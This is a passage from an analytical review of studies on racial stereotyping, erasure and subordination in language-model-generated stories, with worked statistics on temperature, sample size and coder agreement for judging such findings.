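The most direct counter-evidence comes from Soetan's (2026) *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, which tested a model trained on hospital notes. Of 32 significant differences between groups, 21 went in the opposite direction from the word frequencies in those notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man in the same sentence.

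The evidence does not quite support Soetan's conclusion that the bias arises mostly inside the model. The count for Black patients relies on hospital records of race, so it includes notes that never contain the word "Black", and a model cannot learn to link "refused" to "Black" from those notes. ClinicalBERT's developers also started from BERT, which had already learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books. The result does show that counts from one part of a model's training data can be a poor guide to its output.

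*ROBBIE* (2023) finds no strong evidence that models' biases directly reflect how often group names appear in training data. This is compatible with the argument, which concerns the words that appear beside those names. Changing the data and retraining the model is a better test of cause than any of these comparisons.

### What happens during generation

Suppose that a model has learned the three plots in the invented example with exactly the right probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it reproduces the proportions in the data and favours nothing further. At any other temperature $\tau$, the temperature formula amounts to changing each probability $p_i$ to

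$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where $q_i$ is the new probability and the sum runs over all the plots. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to get 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225. It then divides each by their total, 0.445.

| Setting | Ancestral strength | Business | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
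| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The murder mystery's share of the stories falls from about one in seven to one in twenty, and then to zero, although the model has "learned" it equally well in all three rows.

Real models apply temperature to each word rather than to a whole plot, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Low temperature helps a plot with a stock opening more than one that writers begin in a hundred different ways, because each of those hundred openings is unlikely. A common plot without a stock opening could even become less frequent. Clichés tend to have stock openings, so they should become more frequent.

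Changing the temperature hardly affects the output of some models. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models answer survey questions as members of various groups. Llama 3.3, the largest, gave a single answer a probability above 0.999 in 88 percent of cases. Even at a temperature of 2, an answer with a probability of 0.999 would be chosen over a single alternative 97 times in 100. Survey answers are much shorter than stories, but a higher temperature adds little variety when a model's probabilities are this concentrated.

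### Markedness

Markedness is the habit of naming an identity only when it departs from an assumed default, as when a writer calls one person "a Black doctor" and a white colleague "a doctor". The term comes from grammar, where English marks the plural with an "-s" and leaves the singular without an ending. In 1982 the linguist Linda Waugh applied it to social categories, noting that American texts usually omit the race of white people and often mention everyone else's.

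This habit affects the counts even when no writer is hostile. A newspaper that quotes a Black accountant on tax law will probably call her an accountant. It is more likely to write "a Black woman" in an article about discrimination, a history of the civil rights movement or a profile of the first Black woman to hold some office. A model therefore learns what tends to follow the words "a Black woman", which may differ from what people write about Black women in general. That could explain why ancestry and struggle ranked above the generic alternatives in stories, while kimonos and saris mostly ranked below jeans.

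The phrase "a white woman" is also unusual and appears in its own unusual contexts. The stories about Ana and Emily both came from requests that named a race, so a story about "a woman" would be a useful third comparison.

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) built a method around this idea. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being a person of a given race and gender and describe themselves. They collected 2,700 descriptions, or "personas", 90 from each model for each of 15 groups.

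The second part of their method, Marked Words, finds the words that distinguish one group's personas. To study Black women, the researchers compare each word's odds in the personas of Black women with its odds in the personas of white people. They use the rest of the collection to estimate how common the word is in general, so that a few chance uses of a rare word don't count for much. They then divide the difference by its expected random variation to get a z-score, and a word passes if its score is above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Finally, they repeat the comparison with the personas of men and keep only the words that pass both times.

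The words that passed the test for Black women included "strength", "resilience", "beautiful", "braids" and "crown". None of the top words for any group was negative. A list of known stereotypes would have missed most of these words. Measured by such a list, GPT-3.5's white personas were more stereotypically Black than its Black ones, because the list included "tall" and "athletic", which the model used for white people. Marked Words doesn't require a list, so it can detect a pattern made up entirely of compliments.

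The method is limited because researchers have to decide beforehand which group is the default. They chose white people and men, which suits American English better than, for example, Nigerian English. A threshold of 1.96 also selects about one word in forty when there is no real difference between groups. Because the personas contain many words, the words with weaker scores are not very reliable. Cheng and colleagues could not determine whether the positive stereotypes came from the training data or from OpenAI's attempts to remove negative ones.

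Later work suggests that the pattern extends beyond the two older models. When Lutz and colleagues applied the method to five newer open models, the most frequent marked words for Black women again included "strength" and "resilience", along with "ancestors". Those for white men included "computer", "beer" and "honesty". *StereoTales* (2026) has since looked for stereotypes in stories from 23 models in 10 languages.

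### Whether association amounts to discourse

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that words occurring together are not a discourse, because people speak from a social position and for a purpose, while a model has no position to defend and does not rule over anyone.

Held and colleagues answer that coloniality does not depend on intentions. Data and software can preserve an old arrangement even when everyone involved now means well, because new work builds on what already exists. *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur* (Tali Otmani, 2026) makes a similar argument about universities. Institutions once ranked forms of knowledge explicitly, and now the probabilistic logic of models does some of that ranking. Tali Otmani adds that critical thought requires the ability to depart from established regularities,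 and that models are conservative because they reproduce them. This claim is too strong if it means that models cannot produce anything new, but it fairly describes their output at a low temperature.

These replies deal with the missing purpose, which Foucault's definition does not require, and in any case people with purposes wrote the training data.

The objection applies more strongly to counting word pairs. Two words can occur together in a claim, its denial or a quotation, and a table of these pairs counts all three the same way. The pairing of "savages" with "Africans" counts as much in a historian's attack on human zoos as in the original advertisement.

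This problem affects language models less than tables. A model conditions the probability of the next word on all the preceding text it can take in, so the first page of a governor's report leads to different continuations from the first page of an anti-colonial pamphlet. This is close to a statistical version of Pêcheux's idea that a position determines what people can say. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) also turns a theory of discourse into probabilities. It starts from the idea that people construct gender partly through language, and measures how probable gendered words are after a mention of sex characteristics, using nouns for non-human things as a comparison.

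In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026), a program identified the nationality in stories by GPT-4o mini almost perfectly. After the researchers hid the 11 percent of words most strongly associated with particular cultures, the program did no better than guessing. The stories may therefore have differed only in those words, or they may also have had different plots that the program couldn't recognise.

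If stories about Black and white women differed only in this way, Ana and Emily would have different hair and ancestors but would be equally able to become someone else, and the charge that only Emily can would be false. Someone has to read the stories to find out whether they differ in other ways.

### Anti-colonial writing in the same data

Training data also contain anti-colonial writing, and a user can ask for a story of that kind. In the notation above, such a request changes $g$, because "a Black woman" and "a Black woman in a satire of colonial novels" are different conditions that make different continuations likely.

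Much smaller changes also have an effect. Lutz and colleagues sometimes replaced the label with a title and surname, and sometimes wrote the prompt as an interview in which the person states their race and gender. Both changes lowered the share of Black personas containing words such as "resilience" and "strength". The surname result is hard to interpret because a model may not treat the person as a Black American. One model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. The interview result is more convincing because the prompt can state the person's race and still reduce the stereotype.

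Models can therefore write about Black women in more than one way. Claims about them are easier to defend when limited to what they write by default, in response to short, ordinary requests. Few people will ask for a bedtime story informed by Fanon, and a model can learn something but hardly ever produce it unprompted, as OLMo's jeans and chicken showed.

More anti-colonial writing in the data might not change that default much. An essay against the stereotype of the strong Black woman repeatedly puts "strong" beside "Black woman", much as Mudimbe observed of refutations of missionaries. A poem by a Black woman praising her grandmother's strength adds to the same count. A high conditional probability can therefore come from colonial, critical or affectionate sources, and finding out which contributed most requires examining the documents.

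## What models write about Black characters

Researchers have analyzed many generated stories. Their results concern four different problems, though critics often cite them together as if they all showed the same thing.

Stereotyping means linking a group with a fixed trait or role. Bonil and colleagues came across an example of this before their main study, when they asked ChatGPT for a story about a bank robbery and then asked what the characters might look like. ChatGPT described three men with dark or tanned skin and a light-skinned woman whose appearance would "contrast with criminal activity".

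Subordination means giving a character the weaker part in a relationship, usually that of the person who needs help. In studies of stories, erasure mostly means that a group hardly appears. The fourth problem is that models confine Black characters to a few admirable themes. The characters are heroes whom readers will probably like, but they are always strong, wise or brave in the same few ways.

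A model can subordinate Black characters, confine them to narrow roles, or erase them, and it can have one of these problems without the others. If every Black woman in its stories were a queen, none would be subordinate, but all would be confined to a single role. A model that never wrote about Black people would erase them completely but could not subordinate them. A single score for "bias against Black characters" would therefore be hard to interpret.

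The wording of the prompt also limits what a researcher can find. If it asks for a story about a Black woman, the model will write one with her as the heroine, so the results can't show whether it would have included a Black woman unprompted. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) therefore left race out of its prompts. It could then count how often Black characters appeared and in which roles, but it had few Black heroines whose plots it could compare.

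| Study | What the request specifies | Problems it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Shieh and colleagues | A situation, with no race or name | Erasure, subordination, stereotyping |
| Bonil and colleagues | A Black woman or a white woman | Confinement |
| *Clustering discourses* | The same, half the time with a first name | Confinement |
| McKenna and Tshuma | A name, mostly South African | Stereotyping, confinement |
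| *StereoTales* | One trait of the main character | Stereotyping |

The typical Black character is a helpless client in some studies and an unbreakable heroine in others. Both findings can be true of the same model, because the helpless client comes from requests that don't mention race and the heroine from requests that do.

### Requests that mention no race

Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

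The researchers wrote 100 prompts about school, work and personal relationships, each for a story of at most 100 words about an "American", and collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model. Half of the prompts are neutral, such as one about a student who excels in science class. The other half include two characters in unequal positions, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

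Since the prompts don't mention race and the stories rarely do, the researchers inferred characters' race from their first names. They used Florida voter rolls, which list about 27 million people with their self-reported race. In those records, 73.4 percent of people named Jamal are Black and 88.0 percent of people named John are white. Each Jamal in a story therefore adds 0.734 to the count of Black characters, and the remaining 0.266 is divided among other groups.

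They measured erasure with a representation ratio:

$$R_{\text{rep}} = \frac{\text{share of the group among characters}}{\text{share of the group in the US population}}$$

In PaLM 2's neutral stories about relationships, 84.1 percent of characters were white. White people made up 59.3 percent of the population in the 2021 census figures, which gives a ratio of about 1.4, where 1 means that a group appears in proportion to its share of the population. The median ratios for racial minorities ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, depending on the group and the type of story. About 13.5 percent of Americans are Black, so even at a ratio of 0.66, only about 9 percent of characters would be Black.

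Part of this erasure probably comes from models overusing common names. Of the 75,000 stories generated from neutral prompts about work, 11,307 included a John and one included a Jamal. The most common American first names belong mostly to white people, so a model that overuses them will underrepresent everyone else. The method also treats a character named John as mostly white, even when nothing in a 100-word story prevents a reader from imagining him as Black.

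The second measure is the subordination ratio, which uses only the prompts with an unequal pair:

$$R_{\text{sub}} = \frac{\text{share of the group in the subordinate role}}{\text{share of the group in the dominant role}}$$

The ratio of struggling to star roles can be calculated from the researchers' name counts. In the school stories, Jamal was the struggling student 211 times and the star student 40 times. Each story has one student in each role, so dividing the counts shows that Jamal was about 5.3 times as likely to need help as to give it. John was the struggling student 3,005 times and the star student 5,239 times, a ratio of about 0.6. In the stories about work, Jamal's corresponding counts were 154 and 1.

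To avoid relying on single names, the researchers also calculated the ratio for all names above a given likelihood of belonging to one race. They repeated this for every threshold from 1 to 100 percent and took the median for each combination of model, story type, race and gender. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were more often subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations, while white characters were more often subordinate in 1 of 30.

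The pattern is strong, and the abstract of Shieh and colleagues' paper describes stories as "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to omit or subordinate minorities. But the largest ratios are for groups other than Black people. Claude 2.0, for example, presented Latino boys as struggling students about 1,300 times as often as star students. The highest ratio Shieh and colleagues highlight for Black characters is 84, for men in PaLM 2's stories about relationships.

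PaLM 2 also cast a Black girl called Amari as the star student 1,251 times and almost never as the struggling one. Combining her counts with Jamal's would give 1,291 star students and 213 struggling ones, which would hide the subordination. It's therefore important to analyse each model separately, as the researchers did.

Finally, the ratios don't measure how often characters appear in each role. Jamal struggled in 211 school stories, compared with 3,005 for John and 5,939 for Sarah. Someone who read these stories at random would meet far more white characters in need of help than Black ones, but also thousands of successful white characters and hardly any successful Black ones apart from Amari.

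Shieh and colleagues then read a selection of the stories to look for stereotypes. In one by Claude 2.0, a social worker called Sara helps Jamal, a father of three who has lost his job. She arranges grocery deliveries, free meals for the children and a payment plan for his electricity bill. When he thanks her, she replies that helping people is her calling. The researchers interpret this as a "white savior" story, in which Jamal exists to make Sara look good and does nothing for himself.

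The prompt specified both the social worker and a client in need of help. Claude named the client Jamal, and the counts show that it often did so. The researchers call Jamal a single father, but the story never describes him as single. Readers evidently bring their own associations to these characters, which is a reason to have more than one person code the stories, as this study did with two of the researchers as raters.

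The study exists in several versions. A revised conference text, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, changes the headings from "harms" to "patterns" of omission, subordination and stereotyping, and acknowledges that the researchers did not examine how stories affect readers. The latest published version, which Shieh and colleagues presented at a conference on AI and ethics in 2025, is a short abstract that uses the word "harms" again and is based on the same stories from 2023.

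### The 82 stories

Bonil and colleagues, by contrast, named the race in their prompts, asking public chatbots in 2024 to write a short story about a Black woman or a white woman. They kept 82 stories, 48 in Portuguese and 34 in English. OpenAI's models wrote 38 of them, the Brazilian Sabiá models 30 and Meta's Llama models 14.

These are seven versions of three model families, but the same model may count twice because one version is GPT-4o with Canvas, an editing window beside the ChatGPT conversation. If the researchers had spread the stories evenly over versions, languages and races, there would be about three for each combination. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 3 is also old by now.

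An analyst did a close reading of all the stories and picked out passages that seemed to carry a theme, then compared them across models and languages and chose a few to represent recurring meanings. The rest of the team discussed the interpretations. Bonil and colleagues expect that other analysts might read the same stories differently, and they argue that exact replication is the wrong standard for interpretive research.

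That is a fair defence of a claim about what a passage means, but a weaker one of a claim about how often a theme occurs, and the claim of confinement is partly about frequency. The researchers report that ancestry appears in "almost all" of the stories about Black women and that most of these stories centre on strength and resistance. They give no counts, and even with counts, 82 stories may be too few to estimate frequencies well.

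The researchers found three themes in the stories about Black women, including ancestry and inspiration. Ancestry appears in Ana's story and in one by GPT-4o, where Amara feels her grandmother beside her as she speaks for the generations before and after her. In the stories about inspiration, the heroine becomes an example to others. Yara practises capoeira, a Brazilian martial art, and her legacy inspires the city of Salvador. In a story by GPT-4, the heroine already knows she will tell her children and grandchildren about her struggle.

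The third theme is resilience. In one of Sabiá-2's stories, a group of white people surround Ana on her way home from work, insult her and throw stones, and she faces them with her head held high. The narrator says the attackers believed "their racial superiority" gave them the right to do this, and Bonil and colleagues object that the phrase lacks a qualifier like "supposed". This criticism seems too severe, since the narrator has just called the attackers arrogant and prejudiced.

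Stories about white women focus on self-discovery and new beginnings, or on belonging. A tired professional with a busy city life realises that something is missing. She travels to a historic town or moves to the sea, often takes up art, and feels at home with herself. Examples include the stories of Emily and of Eliza, who finds a new beginning in a small coastal town.

Close reading is most useful where the two sets of stories share a motif, such as the heroine's grandmother. In a story by GPT-4o, Eleanor, a white heroine, holds a letter about a love that her grandmother had kept hidden. Counting the word "grandmother" would not show that Amara's grandmother represents a people while Eleanor's is an individual with a secret.

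Bonil and colleagues also conclude that white women get more varied stories. Their own summary of the plots makes this doubtful, because the woman who leaves her office to paint by the sea is also a cliché. White heroines may be confined to a different theme, but theirs, unlike that of Black heroines, lets them change their lives.

Even this difference has exceptions. GPT-4o's Amina makes a new beginning when she leaves her fishing village at eighteen. She works long hours as a tailor in Lagos and wants to "make something of herself". But in the same sentence, she also wants to show her younger cousins and the girls of her village that the world has room for their ambitions. Emily isn't expected to help her cousins through her painting. Black heroines can apparently have ambitions, but the stories tend to justify those ambitions by their value to a community.

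The language of the request also affected the stories. When the researchers asked GPT-4o in English for a story about a Black woman, it often set the story in Nigeria or elsewhere on the African coast and gave the heroine an African name. In Portuguese, it seldom linked her to Africa so explicitly. Sabiá, which its developers had trained further on Portuguese text, wrote more about Brazilian life in both languages.

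Bonil and colleagues cite a study in which Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long had models write personal essays for college applications. The essays tended to be about suffering and struggle when the applicant was transgender or non-binary. If models write struggle into the stories of many kinds of people whose identity the request marks as unusual, then struggle alone is weak evidence of a colonial discourse. The heroine's ancestors are better evidence because they tie her to the history of slavery in particular.

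### Asking a model to remove the bias

Bonil and colleagues next prompted the models to check the stories for bias, and then to rewrite them without it. The models missed the bias the researchers had found and flagged other details instead. GPT-4o with Canvas flagged the "Atlantic" breeze in Amina's story as potentially off-putting to readers who don't know that coast. It also flagged the contrast between a "bustling city" and a village's "dusty roads" as implying that cities were superior.

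The model then revised the passage, changing the "bustling city" to "the city" and the dusty roads to a "small village", and removing the name of Lagos. Amina was still a tailor with an example to set for her cousins. When the researchers asked again, the model described the new wording as biased against rural life. Across the stories, the revisions mostly paraphrased or deleted details and kept the original meaning.

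The revision of Amina's story was meant to reduce stereotyping, but it arguably made the story worse by the critics' own standards. The model kept Amina's role as the inspiring Black woman but erased Lagos and the dusty roads, which were among the few details that distinguished her from any other resilient heroine.

The experiment doesn't show that models are unable to write a different story. The requests didn't specify what was wrong, so the model had to interpret the vague word "bias". The published examples also come mainly from this one story. A user who asked for a heroine with a selfish ambition and no wise grandmother might well have got one. But users have to notice the pattern before they can ask for something else, and the model didn't help with that.

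### The 2,100 stories

The team's follow-up, *Clustering discourses*, used a single model, Llama 3.2-3B, to generate 2,100 stories in Portuguese, half about Black women and half about white women. The model, released in 2024, is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and its results may not carry over to large chatbots.

In half of the stories, the request also gave the heroine's name. The researchers took the most popular women's names from 105 countries and requested five stories about a Black woman and five about a white woman for each name. This was a good precaution because the models had chosen the names in the first study, and a name like Amara may itself lead a model to write about Africa. Here the Black and white heroines have the same names, so the names can't explain a difference between their stories.

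The researchers sorted the 2,100 stories with a program rather than by hand. The program first turned each story into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, so that stories with similar content were close together. It then used a clustering method called DBSCAN to find crowded regions. DBSCAN puts stories in the same cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them, and it leaves stories without enough neighbours as outliers. They chose the settings that gave the tightest and best-separated clusters according to a standard score.

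DBSCAN found three clusters. The published version of *Clustering discourses* gives the share of each group in them:

| Group of stories | About Black women | About white women | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 0 | 98% | 2% | Overcoming racism or poverty to become a doctor, teacher or local leader |
| Cluster 1 | 100% | 0% | Legends about queens, healers, priestesses and warriors |
| Cluster 2 | 2% | 98% | Restlessness, travel, art and self-fulfilment |
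| Outliers | 53% | 47% | Not analysed |

From each cluster, the researchers chose the three stories with the smallest average distance from the other members, which are the most typical, and the three with the largest. Three analysts interpreted these 18 stories and found a respected and beloved Aisha who overcomes hard conditions, a Black Queen who protects the city of Azura by controlling the weather, and a white woman called Sophia who has a stable career and feels she needs something more.

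The clusters separate strikingly by race, but explicit racial labels in the stories may account for some of that separation. As a check on the embeddings, the team trained programs to guess from them whether a story was about a Black or a white woman. The programs were right about 95 percent of the time on average, and some versions were right every time. However, the team's word clouds show that the stories contain terms such as "Black woman", and the team does not report removing them. A program could therefore do well by picking up those words and ignoring the plot.

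The team's reading suggests that the plots differed as well as the vocabulary, since one character is a queen who controls the weather. Their lists of frequent adjectives support this. The list for Black women includes "strong", "wise", "magical" and "determined", while the list for white women includes "anxious", "uncomfortable", "sad" and "hesitant", along with "brave" and "powerful". So the Black heroines lack some unflattering qualities that would make them more like ordinary people.

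The clusters don't support the claim that stories about white women are more varied. Stories about Black women split into two clusters, realistic stories and legends, while stories about white women formed only one. Each group was the subject of half of the 2,100 stories, so the shares in the table imply that the white cluster is about as large as the two Black clusters combined, or slightly larger. Stories about Black women also made up a small majority of the outliers. If anything, this model seems to have varied its stories about Black women a little more, though a different clustering method might give a different answer.

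The most serious gap in the evidence for confinement is that the team did not read the outliers. Confinement is a claim about which stories are missing, and stories that follow no common pattern would be among the outliers. A story about an ambitious Black accountant with no interest in her ancestors, for example, could be among them. The shares don't show how many outliers there were, but reading a hundred of them at random would have been more informative than reading a fourth cluster.

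### Requests that give only a name

McKenna and Tshuma tested more recent chatbots and signalled race through names. Of their 112 prompts to four chatbots, 96 asked for stories and the rest were questions about development. The story prompts combined twelve names with two openings, and each chatbot received every combination. In one opening the character gets out of bed. In the other they collect a "matric" certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family.

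Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships (the areas on the edges of cities where the apartheid government confined Black South Africans) or similar places. They had little money, their relatives had made sacrifices, and they hoped for something better. These stereotypes are about the characters' circumstances and don't make them less likeable. McKenna and Tshuma contrast these characters with the Afrikaner men in the stories, who already have plans and institutions in which to carry them out.

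Mthokozisi Sithole, a character written by ChatGPT, straightens his sheets the way his grandmother taught him and whispers encouragement to himself in isiZulu. His notebook contains a business idea, half-written poems and goals that sometimes feel impossibly big. Schalk, an Afrikaner character also written by ChatGPT, plans to celebrate with his family that night, call his teachers the next day, register at university in January and join the engineering society in February.

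The contrast is vivid, but the two stories seem to have begun with different openings. Mthokozisi has just got out of bed, while Schalk has evidently just finished school and received his certificate, which gives him more reason to plan for January. McKenna and Tshuma's other main example seems to have the same problem. Grok's Nompilo Tshuma listens to a rooster and thinks about a former lover's text message, while its Schalk has won a full bursary to study mechanical engineering.

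The second pair also differs in gender, and McKenna and Tshuma find that the stories give men plans and women of every background feelings and relationships. Nompilo's lack of a career may therefore reflect her gender as much as her race. The 96 stories include fairer comparisons, such as the one between Mthokozisi and Schalk, who both collect their certificates. Counting the characters in each group who had a definite plan would have been more convincing than quoting selected contrasts.

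Gender alone can't explain one reported pattern. In nearly all the stories, whatever the family's race, the father is a stoic man who nods quietly and smells of engine oil, but he is more often dead or missing in the stories about Black men. This evidence is limited because each chatbot wrote only one story for each combination of name and opening.

Other information can easily override a name. Two of the names were the authors' own. ChatGPT's first story about Sioux McKenna placed her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, with a recurring dream about a mysterious man. When McKenna logged in to her own account and repeated the request, the character became a South African researcher who drinks rooibos tea and works on her students' theses. The first story contains no more professional ambition than Nompilo's, although the character is presumably white.

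These tests continued until February 2026, mostly on free versions. The chatbots tested are much closer to current ones than those tested in 2023 and 2024, but companies often change the model behind a free service, so it is hard to tell which model wrote a given story.

### Models of 2026

Cheng and colleagues found in 2023 that personas written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained racial stereotypes at higher rates than personas people wrote from the same prompts. Those models are now out of date, and their successors do very well on the usual tests of bias. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores 99.7 percent on BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. But a model that picks the fair answer from a list may still fall back on a stereotype when it invents a character.

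*StereoTales* addresses this with more than 650,000 stories from 23 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. Most of its authors work at Giskard, a company that sells AI testing and so benefits when tests find problems. They released their stories and code, so others can check the results.

Each request specifies one trait for the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The model generates the other details. Three other language models then label the character's remaining traits. If a model repeatedly adds the same second trait, the researchers calculate the "lift", which is pointwise mutual information without the logarithm. A lift of 2 means that the added trait is twice as common among characters with the requested trait as among all characters.

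The researchers kept links that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 across all models and languages. They then asked 247 people in Britain to rate how harmful each link was as a stereotype, and counted a link as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

All 23 models produced harmful links, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones each. All of them tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models with higher overall user ratings produced, if anything, slightly more harmful links. This is good evidence that models from early 2026 still stereotyped characters in stories, though the companies have since released newer ones.

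The study is much weaker evidence about Black characters. The harmful links highlighted there concern other groups, and none of the ten languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa. The method also can't detect whether Black characters are confined to admirable themes. It records traits such as age, education and job, so a heroine's wise ancestors would not appear in the data. Even when a trait has a high lift, the characters in a group can be varied. If, hypothetically, 3 percent of all characters and 9 percent of Jewish characters worked in finance, the lift would be 3, but 91 percent of the Jewish characters would do something else.

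About half of the harmful links a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Bonil and colleagues' results come mostly from Portuguese stories, so they may not apply to what the same models write in English.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) is another large collection of about 350,000 stories in several languages. The stories come from three small models that are free to download, the largest about the size of the smaller Llama model in the 82-story study. The collection can help show whether a pattern holds across languages, but it contains no stories from the large chatbots that most people use.

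*StereoTales* also compared a neutral request with one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters and one that forbade stereotypical depictions. Encouraging diversity made little difference, while forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of harmful links. A specific prohibition before the model starts writing may therefore work better than a vague request for a rewrite, such as the one that turned Lagos into "the city". The comparison counted only links between traits, so it doesn't show whether a prohibition would also give Ana something to do besides resist.

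## Telling a stable pattern from sampling noise

The third step of the colonial-discourse argument is that the differences between stories about Black and white characters are stable, so a researcher who generated new batches of stories would find the same differences.

Chance can't explain some of the results so far. In Shieh and colleagues' school stories, Jamal was the struggling student 211 times and the star student 40 times. If the two roles had been equally likely, this would be like getting 211 heads in 251 tosses of a fair coin, which practically never happens. But a result that isn't due to chance can still depend on how the researchers worded the request, who read the stories, or how a program turned the model's probabilities into text.

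### Where variation comes from

Sampling noise is the variation that comes from the program choosing its outputs partly at random. It is the only source of variation that reliably shrinks when a researcher generates more stories from the same prompt. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of stories, so generating four times as many halves it.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Lutz and colleagues' interview format, for example, made words like "resilience" less common. "Write a short story about a Black woman" is only one of many requests a user might type. Ten thousand stories from one prompt can show very precisely how a model responds to that prompt, but not how much its responses would change with another.

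Prompts about different demographic groups sometimes differ in wording by accident. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 9,450 prompts into 1,890 sets in which the people described share a gender and an age but differ in race. In 1,729 of these sets, or 91 percent, the prompts also differed in some other way. If a model treats the people in such a set differently, the cause could be a rephrased sentence rather than race.

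Human coders are another source of variation, because two people can read the same story and disagree about whether it contains a theme. Careless slips mostly average out over many stories. But a coder who counts every grandmother as "ancestry" will still be doing so in the ten-thousandth story. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of stories on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders agree on 80 percent of stories, and each finds ancestry in 70 percent. If they assigned the label at random at that rate, they would agree 58 percent of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), so kappa is only about 0.52.

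The sampling procedure can also add bias. A low temperature, for example, makes common plots appear more often than they would under the model's unadjusted probabilities. Drawing more stories at the same setting gives a more precise estimate of these distorted frequencies but does not correct them.

### An invented example with 82 stories

Suppose a researcher collects 41 stories about Black women and 41 about white women, and the heroine draws strength from her ancestors in 30 of the first group and 12 of the second. These numbers are invented because Bonil and colleagues published no counts for their 82 stories.

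The two shares are 73 and 29 percent, a difference of 44 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval is:

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the observed shares, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of stories. The square root, called the standard error, is about 0.099, so the interval runs from about 24 to 63 percentage points. If the researcher repeated the study many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

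So 82 stories can be enough to show that a large difference exists. They are too few to show whether it is closer to 25 points or 60, and they are nearly useless for detecting small differences. The number of stories needed per group is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

This time $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true shares. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (its power). For true shares of 55 and 45 percent, the formula gives about 390 stories per group.

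With 41 stories per group, a study has only about a 15 percent chance of detecting that 10-point difference. The few studies that did detect it would exaggerate it, because with so few stories a difference has to reach about 22 points, more than twice the true size, to be significant.

### Why 400 stories may count as 82

These formulas assume that the stories are independent. Stories from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so each additional one tells the researcher less about what other prompts would produce. The standard correction is:

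$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of stories and $m$ is the number from each prompt. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent stories that would carry as much information as these $n$ stories.

Suppose that 400 stories come from 10 prompts, with 40 stories each, and that $\rho$ is 0.1. The denominator is $1 + 39 \times 0.1 = 4.9$, so the 400 stories are equivalent to about 82 independent ones. Drawing more stories from these 10 prompts would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed $10/0.1 = 100$. If the 400 stories came from 100 prompts instead, with 4 stories each, the effective number would be about 308.

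The same correction applies to anything else that stories share, such as a model version. If the 41 stories per group in the invented example came from seven versions, again with a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about 20 to 68 points, which is still clearly above zero.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using the same prompts for both groups and changing only the racial term. If a prompt about a village festival leads to more mentions of ancestors in everyone's stories, that effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's result from the other's. The difference between the groups can still vary from prompt to prompt, and a study with a single prompt can't estimate that variation, however many stories it collects. This limits what the 82 stories can establish, since the team used one sentence in two languages. Shieh and colleagues used 100 prompts, so their study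 is much better in this respect.

### What a convincing study reports

A study that claims to have found a stable pattern should report most of the following:

- Many paraphrased prompts, with results for each one as well as the average. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about pictures of faces, uses five question templates for every personality trait.
- A matched comparison group, from prompts that are identical except for the racial term. A third set that mentions no race is useful too.
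- Blind coding by at least two people who don't know which group a story belongs to, with a measure of how often they agree. This is awkward when stories name the heroine's race, so someone has to replace the names and racial terms first.
- Hypotheses fixed in advance. A researcher who reads all the stories and then picks the themes that best separate the groups will pick some that separate them by chance. One remedy is to look for themes in half of the stories and count them in the other half.
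- A correction for multiple tests. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 percent level is 64 percent.
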